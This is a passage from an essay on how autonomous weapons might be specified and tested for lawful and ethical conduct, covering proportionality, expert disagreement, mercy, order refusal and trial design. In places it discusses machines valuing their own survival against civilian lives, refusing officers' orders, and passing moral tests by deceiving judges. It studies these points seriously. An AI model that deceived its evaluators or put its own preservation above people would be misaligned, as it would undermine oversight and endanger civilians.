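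An examiner therefore needs a record of how many deaths the drone predicted and what it based the prediction on, because the number of people it actually kills isn't a sound basis for judging it. If it bombs the farmhouse while the family happens to be out, nobody dies, but a reasonable commander might never have ordered the attack.

Civilian harm and military advantage are hard to compare because they have no common unit. People can count civilian deaths, although injuries and ruined houses complicate the total. Military advantage may consist of a destroyed launcher, an open road or a day's delay to the enemy, and its size depends on the rest of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that destroying a command post brings a greater advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat, and that destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings a greater advantage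 than destroying one far from the front.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as military advantage. Some commentators include the safety of the attacker's own forces. Schmitt and Thurnher prefer to consider that safety under the duty to take precautions, and they also leave open whether the survival of the attacking weapon counts. If it did, an army could defend some harm to a farmer's family by citing the value of its sentry gun.

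### Limits that people set before the mission

Armies already estimate how many civilian casualties an attack will cause, using the collateral damage estimate methodology. It takes account of the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, how likely civilians are to be in nearby buildings, and what the buildings are made of. Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason why a machine couldn't do the same calculation. Armies use the estimate to decide how senior an officer must approve the attack. It does not settle whether the attack is proportionate, which that officer judges by weighing the expected harm against the military advantage.

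They suggest automating the weighing by having people fix the acceptable harm for each type of target in advance. A tank might have a limit of one civilian death, which they think would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the limit cannot be changed, it should be very conservative, and the commander should leave the machine behind when the fighting is too light to justify even one death. If it can be changed, the commander can set it before launch or revise it by radio. Later machines might adjust the limit themselves within rules that people have written, for example by tolerating more harm when the tank is part of a large group or is heading for the front.

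They defend this scheme by arguing that a human still makes the judgement, only earlier. Someone decides how much civilian harm destroying a tank would justify, and the commander decides whether that limit suits the place where he is sending the machine. The machine only checks whether an attack would exceed the limit. They compare such limits to rules of engagement and expect armies to set them more strictly than the law requires, because no human will be watching. They also reject the demand for an exact figure, since the law gives commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment" and requires them to be reasonable, not perfect.

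Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on these weapons, argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that proportionality "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data" and that nobody could program a robot to reproduce the human judgement involved. The legal scholar Markus Wagner concluded that autonomous weapons could be used lawfully so rarely that they would be useless, and Jonathan Herbach concluded that keeping humans in the loop might be the only way to comply with the law. These objections are strong against a machine that assesses military advantage itself, but weaker against one that applies a limit set by a person. The dispute is then about whether that person could have known enough when setting the limit.

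An officer controlling a strike can sometimes call it off until the moment of impact, whereas a machine's limits may have been set hours or weeks earlier. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the longer a machine operates without fresh human input, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Civilians' daily routines change, for instance, so a road that was empty last month may now lead to a market. Radio updates can help, but they may not reach machines that are under water or in areas where the enemy is jamming signals.

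Speed partly makes up for this. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) argue that a machine that strikes sooner after identifying a target leaves less time for civilians to wander into the area. If the family runs out of the farmhouse, a fast machine with good sensors may detect them. But speed doesn't help if destroying the launcher now gains much less because the depot's soldiers have already driven away. Someone has to supply that information because the drone's cameras can't.

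### Three options and a missing number

Suppose the drone has three options. A heavy bomb (A) has a 90% chance of destroying the launcher and kills four civilians on average. A small missile (B) has a 70% chance and kills one on average. Waiting for the truck to reach an empty stretch of road has a 40% chance and harms nobody.

Let *V* be the number of civilian lives that destroying the launcher is worth. The value of each option is then its chance of success times *V*, minus the expected deaths:

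**A: 0.9V − 4  B: 0.7V − 1  Waiting: 0.4V**

B is better than waiting if *V* is above about 3.3 (0.3*V* > 1), and A is better than B if *V* is above 15 (0.2*V* > 3). The table shows one value of *V* from each range.

| V | A: bomb | B: missile | Waiting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Waiting |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 | B |
| 20 | 14 | 13 | 8 | A |

A programmer may never write *V* down, but her machine will still act as if *V* had some value. Suppose she tells the drone to use the most effective weapon that is expected to kill no more than four civilians. The drone will drop the bomb, as it would if she had told it the launcher was worth more than 15 lives. If she lowers the limit to three, it will fire the missile, which fits any *V* between 3.3 and 15. Software trained on officers' past decisions has no explicit *V* either, but it must still drop the bomb, fire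 the missile or wait, and each choice is best only for a certain range of *V*. If it drops the bomb one day and waits the next in identical circumstances, its choices imply two different values for the same launcher.

The result also depends on what the program compares the bomb with. Taken by itself, the bomb does more good than harm once *V* is above about 4.4 (4 ÷ 0.9). But it is better than waiting only when *V* is above 8, and better than the missile only when *V* is above 15. A program that checks one weapon at a time, as Arkin's governor does, can therefore approve the bomb when the missile would be the better choice.

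The law does not set *V* or require commanders to choose the best option. An attack becomes unlawful only when the harm is excessive, so a commander who values the launcher at 10 lives should prefer the missile but might lawfully drop the bomb. On Schmitt and Thurnher's reading, the precautions rule might not forbid the bomb, since the missile is less likely to succeed.

Many lawyers object to any such number because whether harm is excessive depends on the case, not just on the ratio of dead civilians to dead fighters. Amichai Cohen, an Israeli professor of international law, describes a view on which the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose, because the rule mainly protects civilians by making commanders take care. Commanders must gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, warn people where they can, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the effects on civilians, and investigate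 afterwards. Cohen says that in the few convictions by international courts for breaking the proportionality rule, the attackers had failed to take all precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone merely for causing too much harm. If an army published its number, the enemy would also know how many civilians to keep beside each launcher, and officers might come to treat a maximum as an allowance.

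These are good reasons not to write a number into a treaty, but the machine's behaviour still implies a value for *V* even if the documents leave it out. If the lawyers are right that nobody should fix *V* in advance, it seems to follow that a machine should not choose between the bomb and the missile.

### Whether a test can have an answer key

An examiner can't mark the drone's choice as wrong without knowing which choice was right. The obvious people to ask are those who study or practise this kind of judgement. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020), an article in the European Journal of International Law, tested how far such people agree. An earlier report on the experiment, *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), gives the detailed figures.

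The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They read about a country defending itself against an unjust invasion. In one case, the defending army could strike the enemy's general headquarters, which would seriously hamper the enemy's war effort. In the other, it could strike a fairly small air base, one of three that the enemy used. Both targets were near densely populated areas, the chance to attack would probably be gone the next day, and the army had no way to attack that would do less harm.

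Participants who thought the target legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, or up to a number of civilian deaths that they named. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. The table shows the numbers they named. The "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of those numbers.

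| Most civilian deaths allowed | Academics | Officers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters, middle half | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |

Even within the middle half of the officers' answers on the headquarters, the highest is nearly seven times the lowest. A few enormous answers raised the officers' average to 11,448. Statman and colleagues proposed a forgiving standard of agreement, under which the width of the middle half should not exceed the median. They divided the academics and the officers into Americans and others, and none of the four groups met the standard for either target. The ratio of width to median was lowest for the non-American academics on the headquarters, at 1.15, and highest for the American officers on the same target, at 5.43.

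Ignorance of the rule does not seem to explain this. The academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. Combat experience and academic discipline made no real difference, but the Americans tended to name higher numbers and agreed less with one another. Statman and colleagues also tried to sway people with irrelevant details, such as the order of the cases or a mention of 30 deaths. They found no effect on the officers and statistically weak effects on the academics and the public.

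Only 66 academics and 99 officers in the experiment named a number for the headquarters, so the figures describe a minority of each group. The cases also gave little context. Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen made the same complaint about another survey on collateral damage, according to its author's reply on the law site Just Security. They also objected that its questions were about outcomes, when the legal test concerns expectations, and that it consulted lay people. The last objection doesn't apply to this experiment, which surveyed officers and academics, but the complaint about context does. A real commander would know far more about how losing its headquarters would affect the enemy.

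Some of the disagreement may therefore be about facts. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who commented on the findings, attributes part of it to different estimates of the military advantage, the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral views. He suggests expressing the advantage as lives saved wherever possible. If the launcher would kill about 20 people before anyone else could stop it, then *V* is 20, provided a soldier at the depot counts the same as a child in the farmhouse. He also suggests asking how many of our own civilians the enemy could justifiably kill for the same advantage. Both ideas would probably bring officers' answers closer together, but they would not settle how to count soldiers against civilians or what to do about advantages that cannot be expressed in lives.

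Experts agree about extreme cases, where the harm is tiny or enormous compared with the advantage, so an examiner can have an answer key for those. Statman and colleagues say that most real attacks fall in between, where the experts' answers diverge. There, an examiner can check that the drone tolerates less harm for a less valuable target, but not that it tolerates the right amount. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan makes a similar point about *V*, which he calls the coefficient that turns military value into permitted deaths. He says that he and his colleagues had hoped experts would help them find it, "but they couldn't".

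A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, doubts that the experts can give practical guidance and proposes thinking about proportionality in terms of virtue. For an army, that might mean choosing commanders who take civilian deaths seriously and trusting their judgement within broad limits. This approach seems hard to apply to a drone, because an examiner can judge its character only from its behaviour.

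### Three ways to write the requirement

An authority could write a fixed cap, such as "never attack a tank if the expected civilian deaths exceed one". Engineers can prove that a program obeys this, and examiners can test it by changing the number of civilians in a scenario. But the cap ignores differences in the tanks' military value, so it will block some lawful attacks and may allow some excessive ones. A cap on *expected* deaths also treats one certain death the same as a 2% chance of killing fifty people. And because the cap applies to each attack separately, a machine could destroy a hundred tanks and kill a hundred civilians, one per attack, without exceeding it. The requirement would therefore also need a limit on total civilian deaths.

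Somebody outside the design team should review the cap on civilian harm. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a weapons review does not generally cover proportionality, because that depends on the circumstances of each attack. This is sensible for a bomb, which has no built-in limit on how many civilians may be harmed to destroy a tank. But when designers build such a limit into a machine, it is part of the weapon, and a reviewer who leaves out proportionality will never examine it.

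The authority could instead require the machine to agree with a panel of experts, for example by attacking only where most of the panel would. This comes closest to the legal standard, since reasonable people judge each case in context. But the same machine could pass or fail depending on who sat on the panel. Going by the numbers they named in the experiment, at least half the academics would allow an attack on the headquarters that was expected to kill 100 civilians, and at least half the officers would not. The authority could use only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, but the test would then leave out the cases where the machine's judgement matters most.

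The third possibility is to forbid the machine to attack whenever civilians may be present. Nobody then has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and the examiner only has to test whether the machine detects people. But very few places on land are always free of civilians, so the authority has to decide how small a chance of their presence to ignore. If it ignores anything below 1%, the machine will sometimes fire when there is a slight chance of killing a civilian. Enemies could also protect themselves, unlawfully, by staying close to civilians.

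Holding fire can also lead to deaths. If the launcher would kill 20 people, waiting leads to 12 expected deaths, because there is a 60% chance that the launcher survives to attack. Using the missile leads to 7 expected deaths, including the civilian it is expected to kill, and using the bomb leads to 6. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest that states might refrain from attacking in doubtful cases when their survival is not at stake, but that a state fighting for its existence may have to rely on its best judgement.

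A ban makes most sense when a person can take over the cases it excludes. One design that Anderson and colleagues describe fires by itself but requests higher authorisation when it expects more than a set level of civilian harm. For the depot, the authority could set that level as close to zero as the sensors allow. A tenth line on the sentry's requirement sheet would then tell it to block the gun and call the guardroom if anyone who is not attacking may be in or near the line of fire. This would include people well behind the target, because a rifle bullet that misses at 80 metres can kill someone several hundred metres further on. The drone would likewise refer the decision about the farmhouse to an officer.

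The officer has no better source for *V* than the programmer had, and another officer might well decide differently. But he can find out whether the depot is still occupied and whether the family has left, and a court can later ask him what he expected and why. If he cannot give a decision in time, the gun stays blocked, and the guards have to accept the resulting danger.

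## Duties that go beyond the law

A machine could follow every treaty rule and still take a shot that most soldiers would refuse. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) gives an example from his time as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan. His sniper team was on a mountaintop near the Pakistani border, watching for Taliban fighters, when a girl of five or six came out with a couple of goats. She walked in a wide circle around the soldiers, looked at them and left. They heard a radio chirping and later realised that she had been reporting on them. Taliban fighters soon arrived, and the team had to leave after the gunfight brought out the whole village.

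When the soldiers talked it over, they thought that next time they might catch anyone who came near and search for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre believes that shooting her would have been legal, because she was scouting for the enemy, but wrong. He concludes that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the law doesn't order anyone to shoot. A machine would kill the girl only if its programmers had told it to attack every lawful target. The legal claim is also less certain than Scharre makes it sound. Burt (2018), reviewing the book for Drone Wars UK, agrees that age doesn't affect whether someone is a lawful target. But by Scharre's account the soldiers understood only later what she was doing, and while they were in doubt they had to treat her as a civilian.

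Still, suppose the machine is sure about the radio. If it is certified only as a lawful weapon, the authority has no grounds to object to the shot. But if it is certified as behaving like a good soldier, it has to hold its fire, because none of the soldiers on the mountain even considered shooting.

### A rule for the lookout

A rule never to fire at a child would be too broad. The Small Wars Journal reports that the Taliban used children as young as 13 to carry out attacks. If a boy of 13 ran towards the guardroom with a bomb, the rule would oblige the sentry to let him kill the guards, and it would give the enemy a reason to recruit more boys. The sentry can also only estimate a person's age from height, build and gait.

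A rule about what the person is doing works better: "Do not fire at anyone whose only part in the fighting is to watch, carry or report. Call the guardroom." This protects the girl even if the sentry mistakes her for a small adult, and still lets the sentry fire at people who are shooting. But it also protects an adult directing mortar fire by radio, and some guards may die as a result. The authority could let an officer decide about adults and add a second rule for children: "Fire at a person who may be a child only if he is about to kill someone and nothing else will stop him in time."

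An examiner would need at least two scenes to test this, one with a child-sized figure holding a radio and one with the same figure carrying a bomb. A machine that never fires would pass the first but fail the second.

The machine should not be able to revise such a rule from experience. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) worries that a robot hit by a rock during an occupation might "learn" that children in general are threats.

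### Accepting risk to spare civilians

Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, an attacker may cause civilian deaths that he foresees if he neither aims at them nor uses them as a means, and the military gain is large enough to justify them. Michael Walzer, a political philosopher, argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that this is too lenient on soldiers. He added that the attacker must also try to reduce the deaths he foresees, and accept risks to himself in doing so.

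Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who was clearing cellars with hand-thrown bombs. The safe method was to throw the bomb first and look afterwards. Richards and a comrade shouted down a cellar twice, heard nothing, and were about to pull the pins when a young woman called out. Her family had been too frightened to answer. If there had been Germans in the cellar, the shouting might have got Richards killed. Walzer regards this conduct as what we expect of soldiers, not as heroism. He sets the limit roughly at the point where further risk would doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

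Double intention requires more than the law does, at least on Schmitt and Thurnher's reading of the precautions rule. Arkin and colleagues include it among the duties beyond the law for which their scoring scheme awards letters.

A sentry gun can fulfil this duty with less sacrifice than Richards could, because it has no life to lose. In the Opinio Juris post of 2008, the law professor Kenneth Anderson therefore questioned whether an ideal robot should copy the ideal soldier, and asked how much civilian harm, if any, it may cause to survive. He allowed that a robot has value as equipment, and that armies will often lose many soldiers to save vital equipment. But he noted that Protocol I allows civilian harm to be weighed only against military advantage. In a war like Kosovo, where one side was overwhelmingly superior, losing one more machine would hardly have reduced that advantage.

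Lin and colleagues reply that military robots cost from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and they question how practical it is to leave such a machine unable to defend itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting longer before firing lowers the sentry's chance of killing a farmer by 1 percentage point and raises its chance of being destroyed by 10 points. If the sentry costs $100,000, the army pays an expected $10,000 to avoid a hundredth of a death, or $1 million per life saved. Scharre describes the Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship that tracks submarines and costs $20 million. With the same probabilities, the price per life would be $200 million. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a cheap sentry to shoot early but a better one for the ship, since a navy could probably save more lives by spending that money in other ways.

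Losing the sentry might also endanger people. Suppose that if it is destroyed, raiders have a 1 in 20 chance of getting in and killing three guards. Waiting then causes 0.015 expected deaths among the guards (0.1 × 0.05 × 3) and prevents 0.01 among civilians. The sentry should therefore wait if a civilian counts for more than one and a half guards, but not if every life counts the same.

Anderson once asked Walzer about comparing these lives, and reports that Walzer did not see how the distinction between combatants and noncombatants could survive if anyone weighed their lives against each other simply as lives. Yet the sentry's waiting time implies a ratio between those lives, just as the drone's choice of weapon implied a value for the launcher. It seems better to state and defend the ratio than to leave it to whoever sets the timer.

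#### Self-defence, capture and warning shots

Arkin and colleagues say that soldiers may lawfully fire even on child soldiers who show open hostility, because soldiers have an inherent right to defend themselves. A machine has no life to defend, so it can use this reason only when it is protecting people. The sentry's rule could be that damage to the sentry alone is never a reason to fire at a person.

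The rule makes little difference to enemy soldiers, whom the sentry may lawfully attack anyway. It matters for a thief who wants the copper cable or a drunk with a hammer. But it would also let raiders in ordinary clothes destroy the sentry with gunfire and then walk in. The authority should therefore treat a rifle shot at the sentry as an attack on the guards too if they are asleep behind it. If the sentry protects only a store of blankets, the authority can accept the loss of both.

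Capture is a harder problem than damage. Lin and colleagues point out that an enemy can trap a robot and recover it intact, whereas tanks and aircraft usually suffer heavy damage first. The enemy might then copy the robot or reprogram it to attack its former owners. But shooting is a poor way to prevent this. China once took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea and, according to Scharre, returned it after the United States protested. If the drone had been able to shoot at the crew that took it, it might have killed sailors from a country that was at peace with the United States. A robot sentry could instead lock its gun, sound an alarm and erase its software when someone carries it off. Lin and colleagues warn that an enemy could exploit any switch that shuts a robot down, so raiders might learn to disable the sentry this way. The army would then lose the use of a sentry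 for the night, but that is less serious than killing a thief.

Warning shots are also easier to demand of a machine than of a human guard, who gives away his position and may be shot in the second or two he loses by firing one. The sentry can take that risk. But the bullet can still hit someone, and a farmer who hears the shot may think he is under attack and raise his own rifle. The rule should therefore require the sentry to use its loudspeaker first, and allow a warning shot only into an earth bank that will stop the bullet.

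### Mercy and honour

Walzer also collected stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath about seven hundred yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. George Orwell spared a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer, was aiming at an Austrian when the man lit a cigarette, and Lussu found he could not fire.

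All these men were lawful targets. Walzer calls sparing them kindness because the soldiers did less than the rules permitted. In a passage that the Open University reproduces, he traces this kindness to the feeling that the enemy is a "poor sod" caught in a war he didn't make, and so the soldier's moral equal. A machine isn't caught in the war in that sense and has no moral equal on the other side.

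Leveringhaus bases an argument on soldiers' refusals to kill. Human agency, as he uses the term, includes the ability to refuse an order, and soldiers have often not fired when told to. An autonomous weapon carries out its programming once it has picked a target, so using one removes the last point at which someone could reverse the decision to kill. He considers the objection that enemy fighters have no right to be spared, and replies that not killing can be morally better even when killing is permissible. Another objection is that bomber pilots at 15,000 feet already can't see whom they might spare. He answers that the pilot still has to decide whether to release the bomb, though he accepts that his argument also counts against many existing weapons. He also concedes that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human agency, so his argument, too, only raises the standard the machine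 has to meet.

Graves's sergeant is a problem for the argument, because humans made every decision and the German in the bath still died. Human mercy is erratic, and a rule could in principle be more dependable. But a rule such as "Do not fire at a soldier who is unarmed and unaware of you" would protect both the bather and an unarmed officer planning tomorrow's attack. And no programmer would have listed the details that moved the soldiers in these stories, which were a pair of trousers and a cigarette.

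Armies have tried to turn this kindness into a general rule. The Union Army's code in the American Civil War forbade firing on sentries except to drive them back to their own lines. According to Walzer, such arrangements never lasted because they favoured the larger and better-equipped army. An army could impose the rule on its own machines without the enemy's agreement, but it would have to give up surprise attacks, and few commanders would accept that.

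The depot sentry would spare the bather anyway, because it fires only at people who are attacking or who ignore a warning as they approach, but a drone that hunts enemy soldiers would not. The most that seems workable for the drone is a rule that, before attacking anyone who poses no immediate threat, it must show him to an officer and wait for a decision. An examiner can confirm that the drone asks and waits, but not that the officer will show mercy.

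Honour is even vaguer as Arkin and colleagues describe it. Some legal acts would insult the character of the military, and a force should then fight in another way or abandon the attack. One part of honour that can be made precise is keeping promises, which the sentry can make through its loudspeaker. If it has told a man that it won't shoot him if he puts down his rifle, and he does, it must keep its promise as long as he does nothing hostile, even if new orders arrive. Examiners can test this easily. An officer should decide whether it would be dishonourable to attack the funeral that Arkin's simulated drone found.

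### The peace that follows

Arkin and colleagues point out that lawful killings can create a new generation of enemies, and that destroying infrastructure used by both soldiers and civilians causes hardship long after a war. For example, a drone that lawfully destroys a bridge might delay a convoy by a day but leave villagers without a road to the hospital for five years.

No behavioural test can directly measure whether a robot soldier's conduct protects the peace after a war, because the effects take years to appear and depend on many other things, such as who wins. A requirement can only use a substitute, such as a list of bridges, pumps and power lines that the machine may not attack without an officer's approval. Testing whether the machine obeys the list would not show whether the list protects the peace.

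The presence of robots may also do harm. Lin and colleagues expect people under occupation to be less willing to trust a force that patrols their streets with robots, because winning them over takes human relationships. Even a sentry that never hurts anyone could make enemies of the farmers it shouts at every evening, and an examiner could discover this only by asking them.

A narrower requirement is easier to test. The sentry must report to an office outside the unit any injury or damage it causes, and include the recording, so that the state can answer to the families. States sometimes pay for wrongs that nobody ordered. Leveringhaus recalls Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base without authorisation and was later charged with murdering seventeen Afghan civilians. The United States compensated those affected.

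The other duty is for the gun to lock itself unless an officer renews permission every 24 hours. Leveringhaus compares autonomous weapons to landmines, since both can go on killing after a war, and he asks how anyone would regain control of, say, an autonomous submarine on the high seas. Daily renewal would solve this problem at the depot, where an enemy could block the renewal only by cutting the cable. The submarine's owners would probably refuse it, because an enemy could disarm the submarine by jamming its signals for a day.

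### Refusing an order

Most armies require soldiers to refuse plainly criminal orders, but no treaty requires a weapon to do so. Critics fear that machines would remove a check on atrocity, because a massacre usually needs many people to obey. Suppose an officer orders a hundred soldiers to fire on a village, and each has a one in ten chance of refusing. If they decided independently, the chance that all would obey would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Real soldiers influence and fear one another, so the true chance is far higher, and massacres do happen. But a hundred machines running the same program make, in effect, one decision, so they will either all obey or all refuse.

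Defenders of robot soldiers can reply that engineers could make sure the robots refuse unethical orders. Lin and colleagues also suggest that robots could watch soldiers constantly and report unethical conduct, and that their presence alone would discourage it. This might help in a case like that of Bales, where there was no order for a robot to refuse. But soldiers may stop trusting the robot and support each other less because they know it is watching them. An army could limit the reports to the robot's own shots and the orders it refuses, but it would lose much of the deterrent.

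A robot should refuse a criminal order, such as an order to shoot prisoners, even if the officer confirms it. Refusal is less straightforward when the robot has information that the officer lacks. Lin and colleagues imagine a commander who orders a robot to attack a house known to shelter insurgents, while the robot's sensors detect many children inside. They ask whether the army should defer to the robot or to the officer, and who would answer for what happens if the robot refuses. A sensible rule would make the robot stop and show the officer what it has detected. If she then confirms the order, the robot could proceed as long as the attack is within its other limits, and a court could later establish what she knew.

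The robot should also be able to refuse orders to fire, even though this will sometimes make it useless. It should never be able to refuse an order to stop, because that would endanger everyone. The requirement might read: "Obey every order to hold fire. Refuse any order to attack a person whom the sheet protects, and send a report outside the unit." Examiners could order such an attack through a real officer's account and check whether the gun stays locked and the report arrives.

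Testers would find it much harder to check for an officer who lies to the machine. Someone who wants a massacre doesn't have to order one if he can mark an inhabited village on the map as evacuated and hostile. The machine would then detect no unlawful order to refuse. Lin and colleagues compare the danger of a rogue officer overriding a robot to the same danger with nuclear weapons, and say the answer is partly to train officers and partly to use procedures and technical safeguards. One safeguard for the sentry would be to let any officer tighten its rules alone but require a second person from another unit to approve any loosening, including changes to the map.

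That raises the question of who controls the refusal rule. The local commander can't, because he is one of the people it is meant to restrain. A foreign manufacturer could, but it could then disarm an army in the middle of a war. The least bad choice is probably the certifying authority, with military lawyers outside the chain of command approving any changes. This would guard against a rogue colonel, but not against a government that wants the massacre and controls both the authority and the lawyers. The critics seem to be right here, because a machine, unlike a conscript, can refuse such an order only if the people who control its software have allowed it to.

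### What to build in and what to leave to a person

The philosopher George Lucas, quoted on the Blog of the APA, holds that morality and legality belong to the whole military system, not only to its machines. On that view, the system guarding the depot could still be merciful even if the sentry can't be, as long as someone in the guardroom has the chance to show mercy.

A man running from the tree line reaches the depot in about 13 seconds, which hardly gives an officer time to wake up, look at the screen and weigh a stranger's life against the guards' lives. The machine itself therefore has to be designed to risk destruction. Engineers can do this, and examiners can test it by comparing how the sentry reacts when only it is in danger with how it reacts when people are. The machine also has to refuse unlawful orders, since an officer may be the one giving them, and tests can confirm that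 it refuses those that somebody thought to list.

Most cases that call for mercy or for thinking about the peace involve no immediate threat to anyone, so an army loses little by leaving them to a person. A soldier taking a bath will usually be there for several minutes, and few bridges have to be destroyed within ten seconds. But the person must be able to make a real decision, and Leveringhaus notes that an operator's ability to override a weapon may be very small in practice. An examiner should therefore check that the officer sees the targeted man and not just a symbol on a map. The examiner should also record how long she takes, because an officer who approves every request within two seconds is not deciding whether to spare him.

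## Designing the tests and scoring the behaviour

With the requirements listed, an examiner could start staging scenes at the depot and recording what the gun does. Some philosophers have proposed a test that doesn't need such a list, because the examiner only has to compare the machine with a person.

### Tests of imitation

In 1950 Alan Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Fifty years later, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the game to morality. In their moral Turing test, the judge asks only about moral questions, and the machine passes if judges identify it no more often than they would by guessing. The test's main attraction is that the judges don't have to agree on a moral theory.

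A machine could pass this test by talking well about surrender and still shoot a man trying to surrender. Allen and colleagues saw that the test relies heavily on conversation, so they also considered a comparative version. Judges read pairs of reports, one of a person's actions and one of a machine's, and say which of the two acted less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't choose it more often than the person.

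The Danish researchers Anne Gerdes and Peter Øhrstrøm took up the idea. Its version for armed robots is called the Moral Military Turing Test. At the depot, an examiner might collect reports of 100 encounters that guards handled and 100 that the sentry handled, remove anything that reveals who handled each one, and ask officers to judge them. Nobody seems to have run such a test. Researchers have mainly used the idea to discuss how to program a moral machine, for example by combining written principles with learning from experience.

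Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected the whole approach in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016). They object that a machine can pass by deceiving the judges or with inadequate reasoning, and that imitation holds it to a human standard even when it could do better. Suppose human guards wrongly shoot four of every hundred people who surrender to them, and the sentry shoots none. Officers who read enough reports will recognise the sentry by its clean record, so it fails the original test, though it could pass by shooting four in every hundred. The comparative version does not penalise a better record, but a sentry that shoots four in every hundred still passes.

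Pretence is a problem in both versions. A machine trained on officers' reports would probably report that it had hesitated and feared for the family in the farmhouse, even if nothing in its software had delayed the shot.

Arnold and Scheutz would rather verify the machine, which means designing it so that people can inspect its reasoning and use it to predict what the machine will do. Human guards are still useful for comparison. The examiner can put them through the same scenes as the sentry and score both against the sheet. She then learns how well attentive people do, without crediting the machine for resembling them.

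### A plan with 144 kinds of scene

To test the sentry against the surrender sheet, the examiner stages a scene, records what the gun does and compares that with what the sheet requires. Suppose she varies five things:

- the signal: weapon down and both hands up, a white flag, a spoken surrender, or one raised hand with a rifle in the other
- the light: day, dusk or night
- the range: 30, 80 or 100 metres
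- the group: the person is alone, or five metres from others who keep shooting
- the intent: genuine or feigned

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations, or cells. The man at the tree line belongs in one of two cells, depending on whether he means to surrender. Running each cell 21 times gives 3,024 trials, which is about enough to be informative about a wrongful-attack rate of one in a thousand.

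In the feigned cells, the actor gives the same signal as in the genuine ones, waits a few seconds and then draws a pistol. The sentry can't see his intentions and doesn't need to, because the plan only requires it to spare him until he draws.

| Scene | Cells | Trials | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, genuine | 36 | 756 | Never fire |
| Alone, feigned | 36 | 756 | Hold fire until he attacks, then fire at him |
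| Mixed group, genuine | 36 | 756 | Fire at the others, never at him |
| Mixed group, feigned | 36 | 756 | Fire at the others, and at him only once he attacks |

The examiner needs one count of the sentry's wrongful attacks and another of attacks that it should have made but didn't. A sentry with a broken firing pin would make no wrongful attacks in the 3,024 trials, but it would fail three-quarters of them, because not shooting is correct in only 756. The examiner should not add the two counts, because a machine could then make up for shooting a prisoner by stopping a few more raiders.

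The 21 runs in a cell have to differ in ways that shouldn't affect the sentry's behaviour, such as the actor's build, clothes and walk. If a simulator replays an identical scene 21 times, the software will probably do the same thing each time, and the examiner will learn about only one scene. The designers shouldn't see the scenes beforehand, or they may adjust the sentry to suit those scenes.

The plan is large but still omits many conditions. Testing each cell in clear weather, rain and fog would triple it to 432 cells and 9,072 trials. Covering the wounded, children and people who speak other languages would require more scenes.

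### Simulation and the test range

Field trials use actors, real weather and a harmless laser in place of the gun. If each trial takes five minutes, 3,024 of them take 252 hours, or about six working weeks. But a third of them have to be run at dusk, and if the right light lasts half an hour a day, those 1,008 trials alone will take 168 evenings.

Most of the trials will therefore have to be simulated. A simulator can produce dusk at any hour and stage scenes that would be too dangerous for actors. But it includes only what its programmers thought to put in. For example, a cold glove may hide a raised hand from the sentry's thermal camera outdoors, and the simulated trials won't test for this if the programmers left out cold gloves.

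The examiner can check the simulator by running each cell once in the field. That takes 144 trials, including 48 at dusk, which need eight evenings. She then recreates the same scenes in the simulator. If the sentry behaves correctly in 143 of the simulated scenes but only 130 of the real ones, she can't rely on the simulated results until someone finds out why they differ.

### Who writes the answer key

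When a man puts down his rifle and raises both hands, the examiner can take the right answer from the sheet. For less clear signals, the examiner can use the verdicts of the attentive soldiers who set the standard for recognising surrender. These soldiers needn't all agree, because the sheet requires the sentry to hold fire if there is even a 2% chance of surrender. If three soldiers out of twenty see a surrender, that is a good reason to mark a shot as wrong.

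The manufacturer shouldn't write the key, because its own machine is being tested. Military lawyers can say what the law requires and soldiers can say what a guard could notice, but neither may know how a local farmer greets a sentry, so the authority should also ask people who live near the depot. These groups should agree on the key before anyone sees how the machine behaves. Otherwise they may be tempted to excuse a bad shot by deciding that the signal was unclear.

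The answer key for proportionality can cover only the extreme cases, and the examiner should record that the machine has not passed any test on the other cases.

### Joining trials to evidence about the design

Trials can't establish everything the authority needs to know. Actors can't show, for example, that no officer is able to loosen the sentry's rules by himself. An assurance case combines trial results with evidence about the design. It is a structured argument that divides a broad claim into smaller ones until there is direct evidence for each. The claim that the sentry spares people who surrender might depend on these:

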